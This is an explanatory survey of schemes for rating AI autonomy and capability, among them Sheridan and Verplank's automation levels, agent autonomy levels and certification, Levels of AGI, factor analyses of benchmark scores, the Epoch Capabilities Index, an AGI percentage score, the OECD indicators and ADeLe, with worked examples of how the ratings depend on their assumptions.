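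Tesla has sued to overturn the ruling, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. In a separate private case, a US appeals court threw out an order that had let Tesla's California customers bring class actions over its self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026).

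### The ten levels of Sheridan and Verplank

In 1978, Sheridan and William Verplank defined a scale of ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. The table paraphrases a later version.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
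| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees, levels 5 and 6 in how the person can stop an action, and levels 7 to 9 in what the person learns afterwards. These properties are related but separate. For example, a computer could let the person veto an action and then keep no record of what it did. In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens proposed replacing a system's single level with separate ratings for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

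*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, went further and advised the US Department of Defense to stop using levels of autonomy. The board thought the levels focused attention on the computer, when a mission depends on how people and computers work together. It also pointed out that a system can be at several levels at once, because operators may delegate some functions while keeping control of others. For instance, a drone might hold its course without help while a person chooses every target.

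*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) argued that autonomy has at least two dimensions, self-sufficiency (how well a machine can manage without help) and self-directedness (how free it is from outside control). A capable machine may have to ask permission for everything while an incapable one runs unsupervised. Ranking these two machines on a single scale requires deciding which dimension matters more.

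Defenders of levels reply that levels help designers compare options. Inagaki and Sheridan, for example, used an extended version of the ten-level scale to generate three alternatives to the standard Level 3 request. There is also some evidence that the degree of automation predicts human performance. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but left people worse at coping when it failed. The harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions.

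This is a good defence of using levels to compare designs of a single function. It doesn't help much with the board's complaint, which was about rating whole systems and planning their development as a progression towards full autonomy.

### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sets out the best-known levels designed specifically for AI agents. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement, and treats this as a design choice separate from capability. It illustrates this with an agent that helps a user understand how generative AI has affected the US economy, using the same model, tools and computer at every level.

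| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises pages while the user runs the project |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan that the user can edit, and shares the work with the user, who can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for feedback, and the user can pause it and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Contacts the user only for things like passwords and sign-off on the report's format |
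| 5 | Observer | Works alone, and the user can only read its logs or shut it down |

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent can use. An agent that does calculations all day without supervision has high autonomy but little agency. One that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and could probably do more damage, despite its lower autonomy level.

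Other schemes order agents by different properties. The autonomy table in Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI names the AI's role instead of the user's. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares this table with the scheme based on user roles. Their shared terms are confusing because a "consultant" is the AI at level 2 in DeepMind's table but the user at level 3 in the other scheme. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) has five levels, AL0 to AL4, based on four dimensions of authority. The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete, using the time skilled people take to do the same tasks. Coding tools also often have permission settings.

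| Scheme | What increases |
|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The agent's independence from its user |
| Levels of AGI autonomy table | The AI's role in the work |
| *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* | The authority that people hand to the AI |
| METR's task length | The length of task a model can complete |
| Permission settings | The actions an agent may take without asking |

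An agent's capability and its permissions can vary separately. A developer may require a model that can finish a day-long task to ask permission for every command, or give unrestricted permissions to an agent that may fail at a ten-minute task. METR's measure is of capability, so it can't show how much freedom a developer has given an agent.

### One coding agent under two schemes

A coding agent might receive a bug report, plan a fix and edit its own copy of the code without consulting anyone, then ask the user to approve the change before adding it to the main product. Under Feng and colleagues' scheme, this agent is at level 4, where the user is an approver. They also place the coding agents SWE-agent and Devin at this level.

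The agent fits two levels on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. It edits its own copy and shows the user afterwards, which is level 7, but it changes the main product only with approval, which is level 5. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* relates each of its own levels to a range on this scale, which is more cautious than matching each to a single number.

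The two schemes can even rank the first agent, A, and another agent, B, in opposite orders. B asks for the user's views on its plan and early work, so the user is a consultant. But once B has finished, it waits ten minutes and then changes the main product unless the user objects.

| Agent | Feng and colleagues' level | Sheridan and Verplank's level for changing the main product |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 |
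| B | 3 | 6 |

Agent A ranks as more autonomous than agent B on the first scheme and less autonomous on the second. A company worried about faulty code reaching customers should probably pay more attention to the second ranking, because A would stop if its user were absent and B would not. The first ranking would be more useful if the company wanted to know how much of its engineers' time an agent would need.

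Feng and colleagues' levels can also be ambiguous on their own. As the level rises, the agent needs less from the user, and the user has fewer ways to intervene. Suppose a coding agent needs only a final approval but lets the user interrupt and edit its work at any time. Two careful assessors could reasonably disagree, one choosing level 4 because the agent needs so little help and the other choosing level 2 because the user has so much control.

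### Testing and certifying an agent's level

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to determine an agent's autonomy level. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and it is at level 5 if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. If not, it tries again with a user who only approves or rejects actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on. The least user involvement that lets the agent reach the threshold determines its level.

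The result depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose an agent succeeds on 62% of tasks alone, 71% with approvals, 85% with consultation and 93% with full collaboration.

| Required success rate | Level |
|---|---|
| 60% | 5 |
| 70% | 4 |
| 80% | 3 |
| 90% | 2 |

The procedure's results also depend on capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. An agent designed to wait for approval would fail when working alone, so the test does detect some design choices. But an agent with no such restriction could also fail because the tasks were too hard. Making it more capable could then raise its level even if its developer had not changed how it interacts with users.

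They describe the procedure as a sketch and report no trial of it. They also give no figures on rater agreement, which matters because the last step requires someone to read a record of the user's involvement and match it to a level. A study like the SPICE trials could measure agreement by having several assessors rate the same records independently, and would be fairly cheap.

Agreement would matter more if the levels had consequences. Feng and colleagues suggest that a government agency, nonprofit or company could issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it behaves, and the certifier would run its own tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate if a new tool or operating environment invalidated it.

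*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses Feng and colleagues' five levels to help sort companies' own agents by risk, with stricter governance at higher levels, but it simplifies the level descriptions. In the original, a level 4 agent contacts the user for approval of important actions and also about missing passwords and failures it can't resolve. In ARC's summary, it contacts the user only for approval in specified risky situations. An agent that often stops to ask for passwords could therefore be at level 4 under the original description but fit none of ARC's levels well.

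Stricter rules at level 5 would give developers a reason to add an approval step and claim level 4. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can earn money on its own after one simple approval, which poses about the same risk as an agent that needs no approval. They also worry that users who have lost interest will approve actions without reading them. A certifier could check for this by planting harmful actions among the approval requests and counting how many the users reject.

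## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Levels of AGI is a scheme for rating AI systems by comparing their performance with people's. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed it in 2023, and Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) published it as *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They cite SAE's driving automation levels as a precedent, but their main levels describe a system's ability rather than how a person and a machine divide the work.

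The researchers reviewed nine definitions of AGI and concluded that a useful definition should concern what a system can do, not how it works or whether it has been deployed. They also left out physical tasks. Their scheme combines performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks it can do that well).

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
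|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Not applicable | Calculators | Online services that pass tasks to human workers |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
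| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

A general system handles a wide range of tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning new skills. Its level is the minimum performance it reaches on most of them, so a Competent AGI could still be superhuman at a few.

A separate table covers autonomy. Morris and colleagues suggest that greater ability "unlocks" more independent roles for AI.

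| Autonomy level | Role of the AI | Ability likely to unlock it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | Tool | Competent narrow AI |
| 2 | Consultant | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3 | Collaborator | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4 | Expert that leads the work | Expert AGI |
| 5 | Independent agent | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

The last column forecasts when each role will work well.

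### The comparison with skilled adults

Percentiles work well for a single task because they need only the order of the scores, but they depend on the comparison group. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, such as people fluent in English for a test of English writing. For programming, that group could be everyone who has finished an introductory course or only people who program for a living.

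"Levels of AGI" sets its levels by comparison with skilled adults, but one of its examples departs from this rule. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because the pictures are better than most people can draw, and most people are not skilled illustrators. The paper also leaves open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. If they may, the 50th percentile of their performance will rise as the tools improve, and a model could drop a level without changing.

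Morris and colleagues give no reason for choosing the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles. If skill follows a normal distribution, these points are 0, 1.3 and 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, so the steps between them are similar in size. Level 5 means outperforming all humans, so its position depends on how many people are compared. The best of a thousand people is typically a little over 3 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million nearly 5.

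Measuring the higher levels also requires large comparison groups. Suppose a system is truly at the 98th percentile, which is Level 3. If evaluators compare it with 100 randomly chosen skilled adults, there is a 40% chance that at most one of them will beat it and it will be rated Level 4.

Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks count, what share of them a system must pass or whether any are compulsory. They propose a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks, but they did not build one. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Morris calls the choice of tasks "an active area of research".

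In the same article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raises a problem that better tasks might not solve. A person who passes the bar exam can usually do other things that the exam doesn't test, but a machine with the same score may not be able to. A human percentile may therefore predict much less about a machine than about a person.

### An uneven model

A hypothetical model has the following percentiles on ten tasks. It does at least as well as an unskilled person on all of them.

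| Task | Among everyone with the skill | Among people who use it at work |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems | 99 | 92 |
| Medical questions | 99 | 65 |
| Translation | 98 | 60 |
| Programming | 97 | 75 |
| Summarising reports | 96 | 80 |
| Short essays | 95 | 70 |
| Planning a project | 70 | 40 |
| Reading charts | 60 | 30 |
| Learning unfamiliar software | 45 | 20 |
| Knowing when to ask for help | 30 | 10 |

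Its general level is the highest one whose percentile it reaches on the required share of tasks.

| Required share of tasks | Everyone with the skill | People who use it at work |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | Level 3 | Level 2 |
| 80% | Level 2 | Level 1 |
| 90% | Level 1 | Level 1 |

The same model can be rated Emerging, Competent or Expert, depending on how one reads Morris and colleagues' definition. They define the levels by performance on "most" tasks but expect the required share to be "a very high percentage".

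The choice of tasks also affects the results. If the last two tasks, which are metacognitive, were compulsory, the model would be at Level 1 under every rule. If the testers dropped them, the model would reach Level 2 even under the strictest rule in the first column. If the testers instead counted programming as five tasks, one for each of five languages, and the model had the same percentile in each, the share of tasks at or above the 50th percentile in the first column would rise from 80% to 86%.

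Morris and colleagues recommend that developers publish a model's mixture of performance levels, which would avoid much of this difficulty. The mixture would also be more useful for judging risk, because a model can be weak at most tasks and still have a dangerous skill. Their example is a system that becomes strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning.

"Levels of AGI" reports no study of whether independent assessors would give a system the same level, and it describes the placement of its example systems as approximate.

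### Whether AI ability has one dimension

A single scale of general levels makes most sense if models that are better at one kind of task are usually better at others. Researchers test this with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities, or factors, that could explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. In people, a general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in cognitive test scores.

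Early studies of language models seemed to conflict. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (the ability to predict text). *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a strong general factor, and *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) in effect found one too.

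Three later analyses also found one dominant dimension: Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation explained | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, 82% together | Few models, and a poor statistical fit |
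| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor, 66% | No tests of visual processing, memory or speed |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | First component, nearly 80%; first three, about 97% | The main analysis covers only models without later fine-tuning |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% | The benchmarks may test much the same thing |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component, 90% | Very few models and tests |
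| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | First component, about half | Estimates fill in the missing scores |

The percentages are not directly comparable, partly because they depend on the number of tests. If every pair of *k* tests has a correlation of *r*, the first component explains (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variation. With a correlation of 0.5, it explains 63% for four tests but 52% for 27.

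The disagreement between the first two studies is also smaller than it looks. Burnell and colleagues' three factors were positively correlated, so a general factor could partly explain them. Ilić and Gignac could not fit their data with just one factor. They had planned a model with four abilities under a general one, but it failed, and they settled on a general factor plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading.

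The choice of tests probably explains much of the remaining difference. Four of Burnell and colleagues' tasks measured language modelling directly, and these formed their own factor. The *ADELE technical blog*, by researchers who rate the demands of individual tasks, points out that factor analysis needs tests covering most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists spent decades assembling such a set for people, and AI may need a different one.

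Even with a strong general factor, models often rank differently on different benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 in its data between benchmarks from different categories. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, two benchmarks with that correlation rank about one in four pairs of models in opposite orders. Some of these reversals may be due to noise, whose sources and size researchers have rarely measured, according to *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026). A general level therefore summarizes a large group of models reasonably well, but it doesn't reliably show which of two similar models is better at a given job.

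### Scale, shared training and new models

A general factor may exist because some models are much bigger than others. Suppose a model's programming ability is *s* + *u* and its legal ability is *s* + *v*, where *s* is the effect of its scale, and *u* and *v* are unrelated effects of other design choices, each with a variance of 1. The correlation between the two abilities is then Var(*s*)/(Var(*s*) + 1). In a sample that runs from tiny models to huge ones, Var(*s*) might be 9, which gives a correlation of 0.9. Among models of equal scale, Var(*s*) is 0 and so is the correlation.

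Real models fit this picture fairly well. Within each family of models, Ruan and colleagues found that the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Ilić and Gignac found a weaker correlation, 0.54, with the number of parameters, but parameter count doesn't reflect how much data the developers used. To separate the influence of scale from that of ability, Kearns built a statistical model in which scale affects several abilities, which in turn affect benchmark scores. This model removed the dominant factor and predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a model based on scaling laws did.

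Time has a similar effect, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Krakauer adds that models, unlike people in a psychological study, are not independent, because developers design each one to improve on earlier ones, train them on overlapping internet text and optimise them for known benchmarks. When Krakauer looked at shorter periods, the first component's share on four benchmarks fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after the arrival of models specialised in reasoning. The second figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence that abilities are becoming less correlated.

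Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores.

Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world in a second component, which it nicknamed "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models scored high on it because they were relatively good at acting as agents and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. This matched Anthropic's apparent priorities, but the component was only borderline significant. Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, which also hints that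 developers can change abilities separately.

The difference between the two worlds matters most when a developer builds something new. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. A model trained mainly on biology could have a modest general score but exceptional biological ability. A general factor among past models gives little assurance that this won't happen, because it reflects how developers have built models so far.

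### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single number instead of a level. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The underlying paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), had funding from Google DeepMind and contributors from its safety team, but Epoch AI runs the index independently.

The method is a two-parameter item response model, with whole benchmarks in place of test questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model with capability *C* on a benchmark with difficulty *D* and slope *α*:

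expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−*α*(*C* − *D*))

Epoch AI estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together from the available scores, without using release dates or compute. Estimating them together lets it compare two models that have no benchmark in common, if other models' scores link their benchmarks. It then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a 90% interval relative to those two.

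Because their slopes differ, the benchmarks have no single order of difficulty. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 should score higher on WeirdML (39%) than on ARC-AGI (25%), while a model at 150 should score lower on WeirdML (59%) than on ARC-AGI (72%).

The index assumes that a single capability predicts scores on every benchmark, apart from noise. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may therefore get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. It also publishes separate versions for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model can score 160 for mathematics and 155 overall, which shows how much the choice of benchmarks matters.

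The data can also introduce error, because developers may report only their best results or train for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI reduces the problem of selective reporting by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards. It also requires at least four of a model's scores to fall between 10% and 90%, the range in which benchmarks best distinguish between models.

Epoch AI treats the index as an interval scale, on which the step from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as the step from 140 to 150. The equal steps come from the assumed shape of the curves. Stretching the top of the scale and redrawing every curve to match would change the size of the steps but not the scores the index predicts. Equal steps may also correspond to different gains in practice. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of task that models could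 complete on METR's measure, and 10 points to roughly a fourfold increase.

Some uses, such as judging whether AI progress is accelerating, depend on the steps being equal. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used the index to check whether academic papers test up-to-date models. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind the best one available, which *Frontier Lag* describes as 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. That ratio requires an interval scale. The finding that most papers test weaker models is much safer because it requires only that the index rank models correctly.

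### A percentage score for AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. It uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence to divide cognition into ten domains, each worth 10% of a total score, and a score of 100% would mean AGI. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that these domains leave out six of the theory's broad abilities, which are mainly physical or sensory, such as smell and touch.

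| Domain (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

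This definition is more specific than Levels of AGI because it lists the domains and includes a rule for combining them. The profile also exposes a weakness in the factor studies. Some of their evidence for a general factor comes from test batteries that leave out the areas where models are most uneven. GPT-5 scored lowest on storing long-term memories and on speed, and Ilić and Gignac had no tests of memory or speed.

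Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten domains equally to emphasise breadth, which gave GPT-5 a score of 57%. Other weights would give very different totals. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven domains shared the remaining 40%, GPT-5 would score 74%. If the three memory domains counted for 20% each instead, it would score 44%. The 57% score therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI in any sense other than this equally weighted total.

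*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the scores, because high scores in some domains offset low ones in others and can hide a complete absence of ability in one domain. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would prevent this. But it would give both models zero, because both scored zero for long-term memory storage, and so would hide a large improvement.

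The ranking of the two models is much more robust than either total score. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain, so no positive weights could put GPT-4 ahead.

### Where current models stand

Morris and colleagues revised their paper in September 2025, renaming Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" and still listing Competent AGI as not yet achieved. But their examples of general systems date from 2023, and they rated those systems only Emerging at mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics, so the published rating is a poor guide to newer models. The highest overall score Hendrycks and colleagues report is 57%, for GPT-5, a 2025 model. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* quotes 58%, apparently from an earlier version.

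People can therefore agree about what models can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it found that the claim held under a definition based on task performance but not under Levels of AGI or the percentage score. One person did all the scoring, so it is unclear whether other assessors would reach the same verdicts.

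The ECI is the most up to date of the three because Epoch AI refits it as new results arrive, which can slightly change the scores of older models. Epoch AI put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at 162.5, with an interval of about 159 to 165. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, scored 161.7, with almost the same interval. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the chance that Claude Fable 5 is more capable is only about 60%.

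## The OECD capability indicators and the ADeLe scales

Levels of AGI gives each AI system one overall level. Two other schemes rate separate abilities and define each level more fully. The OECD published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025 to show governments how AI compares with people. ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", is a research method that rates the difficulty of individual questions and infers a model's abilities from which questions it answers correctly.

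### How the OECD's experts set the levels

The OECD's nine indicators cover language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, critical thinking (including metacognition), knowledge (including learning and memory), vision, object handling and robotics. Each indicator has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving information as Google Search does. At level 5, AI can simulate every aspect of the corresponding human ability.

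The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes how a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales. They wanted each level to mark a qualitative advance that a non-specialist could understand. Another 25 researchers reviewed the scales in late 2024. The experts placed AI at the highest level where its performance was robust and reliable. The rating applies to the field as a whole, so AI can be at a level even if no single system can do everything the level describes.

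The evidence behind the OECD indicators is stronger for some scales and levels than for others. Language and vision have decades of benchmarks, but social interaction and creativity lack formal tests. Standard benchmarks often exist for the middle levels, while experts had to estimate performance at some of the higher ones. The evidence is therefore weakest at the highest levels, which matter most for claims about AGI, since the OECD suggests AGI could mean level 5 on all nine scales.

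The OECD also acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so level 3 on one scale may be a higher standard than level 3 on another. Most scales combine several dimensions, too. If a social interaction scale covered both recognising emotions and remembering past conversations, for example, it would be unclear where to place AI that could do only one.

The published ratings date from November 2024, before reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, became common. The OECD gave formal reasoning as an example of a limited ability, but that no longer fits the best models. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026, a monthly expert survey, and eventually new tests for levels that no test covers. It has also published an AI Exposure Measure, which maps the indicators to occupations and includes an "AI Capability Gap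 Index", according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. Any index that subtracts one level from another assumes that the levels are evenly spaced, and the OECD's method gives no reason to think they are.

### How ADeLe finds a model's level

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents 18 rubrics for rating what a question demands. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, features that make it harder without requiring more ability. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to 5+, with three example questions per level.

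In one well-known puzzle, the solver must say where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away. This puzzle might rate level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing nearly 290,000 ratings.

To find a model's ability in logical reasoning, an evaluator would:

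1. Select the questions on which no other demand is higher than logical reasoning. A question at level 3 for logic and level 2 for everything else counts. One at level 3 for logic and level 5 for natural science does not, because the model might fail it for lack of science.
2. Calculate the model's success rate at each level.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates.
4. Find the level at which the curve falls to 50%.

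Suppose a model has these results:

| Demand for logical reasoning | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 92% | 82% | 62% | 38% | 18% |

The curve 1 / (1 + e^(*d* − 3.5)), where *d* is the demand level, fits these figures and falls to 50% at *d* = 3.5, so the model's ability is 3.5. In practice, Zhou and colleagues use the area under the curve, which is almost the same (3.53 here) and can't be negative.

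The 50% standard is a convention, and other standards would give different levels. The model's level would be 2.1 if users needed it to succeed 80% of the time, and 5.7 if a 10% success rate were enough, as it might be for someone who can attempt a dangerous task many times.

An ability score has an advantage over a benchmark percentage because it depends much less on the mix of easy and hard questions. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge, based on about 3,800 questions, 62% of which it answered correctly. If evaluators put 500 copies of each level 5 question in the test, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

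The scores can also explain results that look contradictory. A small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, both tests of mathematical reasoning. Its ability score for quantitative reasoning is 4.5. A typical GSM8K question requires level 2, while OlymMATH Hard questions require around level 4 or 5 on some scales.

### Agreement between people and GPT-4o

Five of the paper's authors tested the rubrics on 900 ratings, 50 per scale, each made by three people. They measured agreement with the r_WG index, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that random choices would produce. Perfect agreement scores 1. The average was 0.83, and the scales ranged from 0.70 to 0.91. The raters then discussed differences of two or more levels and settled smaller ones by majority vote. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged 0.86.

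These figures are less impressive than they look. Random choices among six levels have a variance of 35/12, or about 2.9. Two ratings one level apart have a variance of 0.5, which gives an r_WG of 1 − 0.5/2.9 = 0.83. Two people could therefore match the human average while disagreeing by a level on every question. Unlike kappa, the index doesn't adjust for how often raters use each level, so it can be high simply because most questions fall in the same few levels. The raters had also helped to develop the method, which tends to raise agreement.

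### Predicting success on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the ratings could predict which questions each of 15 language models would get right. For each model, they trained a predictor on each question's 18 demand ratings and a measure of how hard the question is to guess. They compared these predictors with a fine-tuned Llama model given the text of the questions, and with a simpler predictor based on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers.

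The table gives each predictor's average AUROC. This is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question the model got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Questions | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
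| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand ratings did best on unfamiliar material, where prediction is most useful. Their probabilities were also more accurate, with an average error of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks, against 12 for the fine-tuned model and 11 for the embeddings. But their advantage on new benchmarks varied between models. The prediction scores for GPT-4o were 0.83 with demand ratings and 0.74 with the fine-tuned model, while those for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 were 0.71 and 0.70. In their 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results for strong models partly to a shortage of very hard questions.

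The table is better evidence for the question ratings than for the models' ability levels, because the predictor learns from each model's past answers and never uses the model's ability scores. In the paper's supplement, Zhou and colleagues also tried a formula that simply compares a model's abilities with a question's demands. At its best setting, the formula had an AUROC of 0.76 on the questions used to estimate the abilities. The same kind of formula scored 0.70 with Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of educational goals.

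### Order and equal steps

Zhou and colleagues say that ADeLe's levels form a ratio scale, so a level 6 question is twice as demanding as a level 3 question. They base this claim on how many people could answer each question. As a rule of thumb, one person in 100 can answer a question at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4, with the same tenfold drop at every step. But they took the rule from rough patterns in education and left proper calibration to future work, so nobody knows whether the steps are equal.

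Even with perfect calibration, whether level 6 is "twice as demanding" as level 3 would depend on where the scale starts. Under the rule of thumb, one person in 10² can answer a level 3 question and one in 10⁵ can answer a level 6 question, so the ratio of the exponents is 2.5. The paper's more formal definition is based on finding a correct answer in a sample of 10³ people for level 3 and 10⁶ for level 6, which gives a ratio of 2.

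The successful predictions mainly support the order of the levels, not the spacing between them. The predictor is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that split questions at thresholds, such as whether the demand for logic is above 3. Relabelling levels 1 to 5 as 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50 would hardly change its predictions. Logistic regression does depend on the spacing, and it did somewhat worse, with an AUROC of 0.71 on new benchmarks. But this simple version also ignored interactions between demands, so its lower score doesn't show that the steps are unequal.

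Zhou and colleagues found more direct evidence for the order. On questions where a given demand was at least as high as any other, models succeeded less often as that demand rose, on every scale except spatial reasoning. The fitted curves would not show this exception, because the method assumes that every model fails at an imaginary level 20 and gives that point half the total weight. This makes the curve slope downwards even if the real results don't.

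The decimals in an ability score are less reliable than the order of the levels. If the step from level 3 to level 4 were twice as big as the others, level 4 would be at 5 on the scale, and the model in the example would have an ability of about 4 instead of 3.5. It would still be between the same two levels.

### The two schemes compared

| Question | OECD indicators | ADeLe |
|---|---|---|
| Does each scale measure one property? | Most combine several | Each rubric describes one demand, but some demands are closely correlated |
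| Do raters agree? | The method relies on expert review, without a trial of independent ratings | Fairly well, though differences of one level may be common |
| What justifies the cut points? | Experts' views of what counts as a qualitative advance | Rough estimates of how many people could answer |
| Do the levels predict anything? | Untested | Success on new questions and tasks |
| How do people behave when levels matter? | Untested | Untested |

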